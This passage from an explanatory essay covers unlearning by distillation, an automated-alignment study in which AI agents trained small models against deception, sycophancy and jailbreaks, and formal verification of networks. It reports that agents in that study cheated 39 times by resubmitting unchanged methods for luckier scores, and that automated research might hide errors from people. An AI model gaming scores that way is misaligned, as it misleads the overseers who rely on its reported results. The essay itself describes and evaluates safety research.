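A programmer could make the same sort of superficial repair by hiding a menu item and leaving its code in place. But a reviewer comparing the two versions would see that the code was still there.

Training a second network can remove knowledge more thoroughly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a fresh or partly scrambled network to imitate the outputs of a model after unlearning. Since that model no longer displayed the unwanted knowledge, the new network had little chance to learn it. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the new network resisted relearning about as well as one that had never seen the unwanted data. The evidence still comes from attempts to recover the knowledge, and a better attempt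 might succeed.

### Ten failures and their side effects

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is an unusually careful example of checking fixes to networks. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy) and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and tried again, for up to two days.

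To check whether a fix worked, Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks for the behaviour in question and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method had to work on every benchmark to score well. If a method closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average would be 53%, but its geometric mean would be zero. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, held longer simulated conversations with the models, and repeated the training on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods improved on the untreated models in nearly all of these tests. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results didn't generalise.

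Chen and colleagues checked for side effects by testing general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for its score on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This catches large losses but can miss moderate ones. On a 500-question test, for example, a score of 60% has an interval of roughly 56% to 64%, and a score of 52% has one of roughly 48% to 56%. These intervals just overlap, so a fall of eight points could pass. The check also compares averages, so it doesn't count negative flips, which are questions the original model answered correctly and the changed model gets wrong.

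*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) concerns a side effect that such tests could easily miss. Training a model to keep correct answers when a user merely objects may also make it less likely to correct wrong answers when the user supplies evidence. A model that never changed its answers would score very well on a test of resistance to pressure, and its scores for knowledge and mathematics might not drop.

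Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure, and that they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They also note that choosing the best of about 150 methods favours those with lucky scores. In most of the 39 cases of cheating that the researchers confirmed, an agent tried to get a luckier score by resubmitting an unchanged method. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers, but the humans couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a score.

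A later experiment used stricter checks on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues rejected any result that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more aware that it was being tested. The best result scored 65%, against 72% for the released model. These checks are close to a programmer's regression tests, and the experiment shows that Boiten was too pessimistic about what developers can do. The method works for failures that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when people don't know how to measure a failure, automated research could look convincing, contain serious errors that nobody notices, and leave people wrongly confident that a model is safe.

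### What can be proved about a network?

Some statements about networks can be proved for every input in a range. Suppose the two-weight network has settled on the weights 0.6 and 0.7, and its inputs may each differ from 1 and 2 by up to 0.1:

```
smallest output     0.6 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1.9     = 1.87
largest output      0.6 × 1.1 + 0.7 × 2.1     = 2.13
```

The output is therefore within 0.13 of 2 for all the infinitely many inputs in that range. In a network with more layers, a verification program can compute such ranges layer by layer, but they soon become too wide. For example, if two neurons both copy an input between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but a calculation that uses only the two ranges gives anything from −1 to 1. Better methods track how the neurons' values are related or divide the problem into cases, but the number of cases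 can double with each neuron.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), applied this kind of reasoning to networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. They checked, for example, that the output is never "clear" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. An engineer can understand that requirement and write it down exactly.

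Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2024. The competition has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, far more than the aircraft networks but less than a fiftieth as many as Llama 3.1 8B. A proof about an image classifier usually shows that small changes to the pixels of one particular photograph won't change the answer. It doesn't cover other photographs or establish that the answer was right.

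Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof of its accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and one way to prove the network's accuracy is to try them all. But if the network works by attending most strongly to the largest number and copying it, much of the proof can consist of comparing numbers in pairs, of which there are only 4,096.

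The shorter proofs guaranteed less. A proof must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out, and many small omissions can add up to a large possible error. Across 151 networks, Gross and colleagues found that more accurate explanations gave better guarantees, so such proofs are a demanding test of whether researchers have understood a network. In a follow-up paper, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 inputs, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Both tasks are tiny, and nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

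Larger proofs would still need a precise statement to prove. "Returns the largest number" is easy to state precisely, but no one has written a formula for honesty or for good advice about a tax return. Most commercial software has no formal specification either, and nobody could prove that one of Goedecke's products does what its customers expect. But its engineers can prove narrower statements that apply to every run, such as that one part of the program never writes outside its own memory. Rust's compiler checks much of this automatically each time Bun's developers change the code. Chatbot developers can get such guarantees for the ordinary code around the network, for example that no payment goes out without a person's approval, but not yet for the network's advice.
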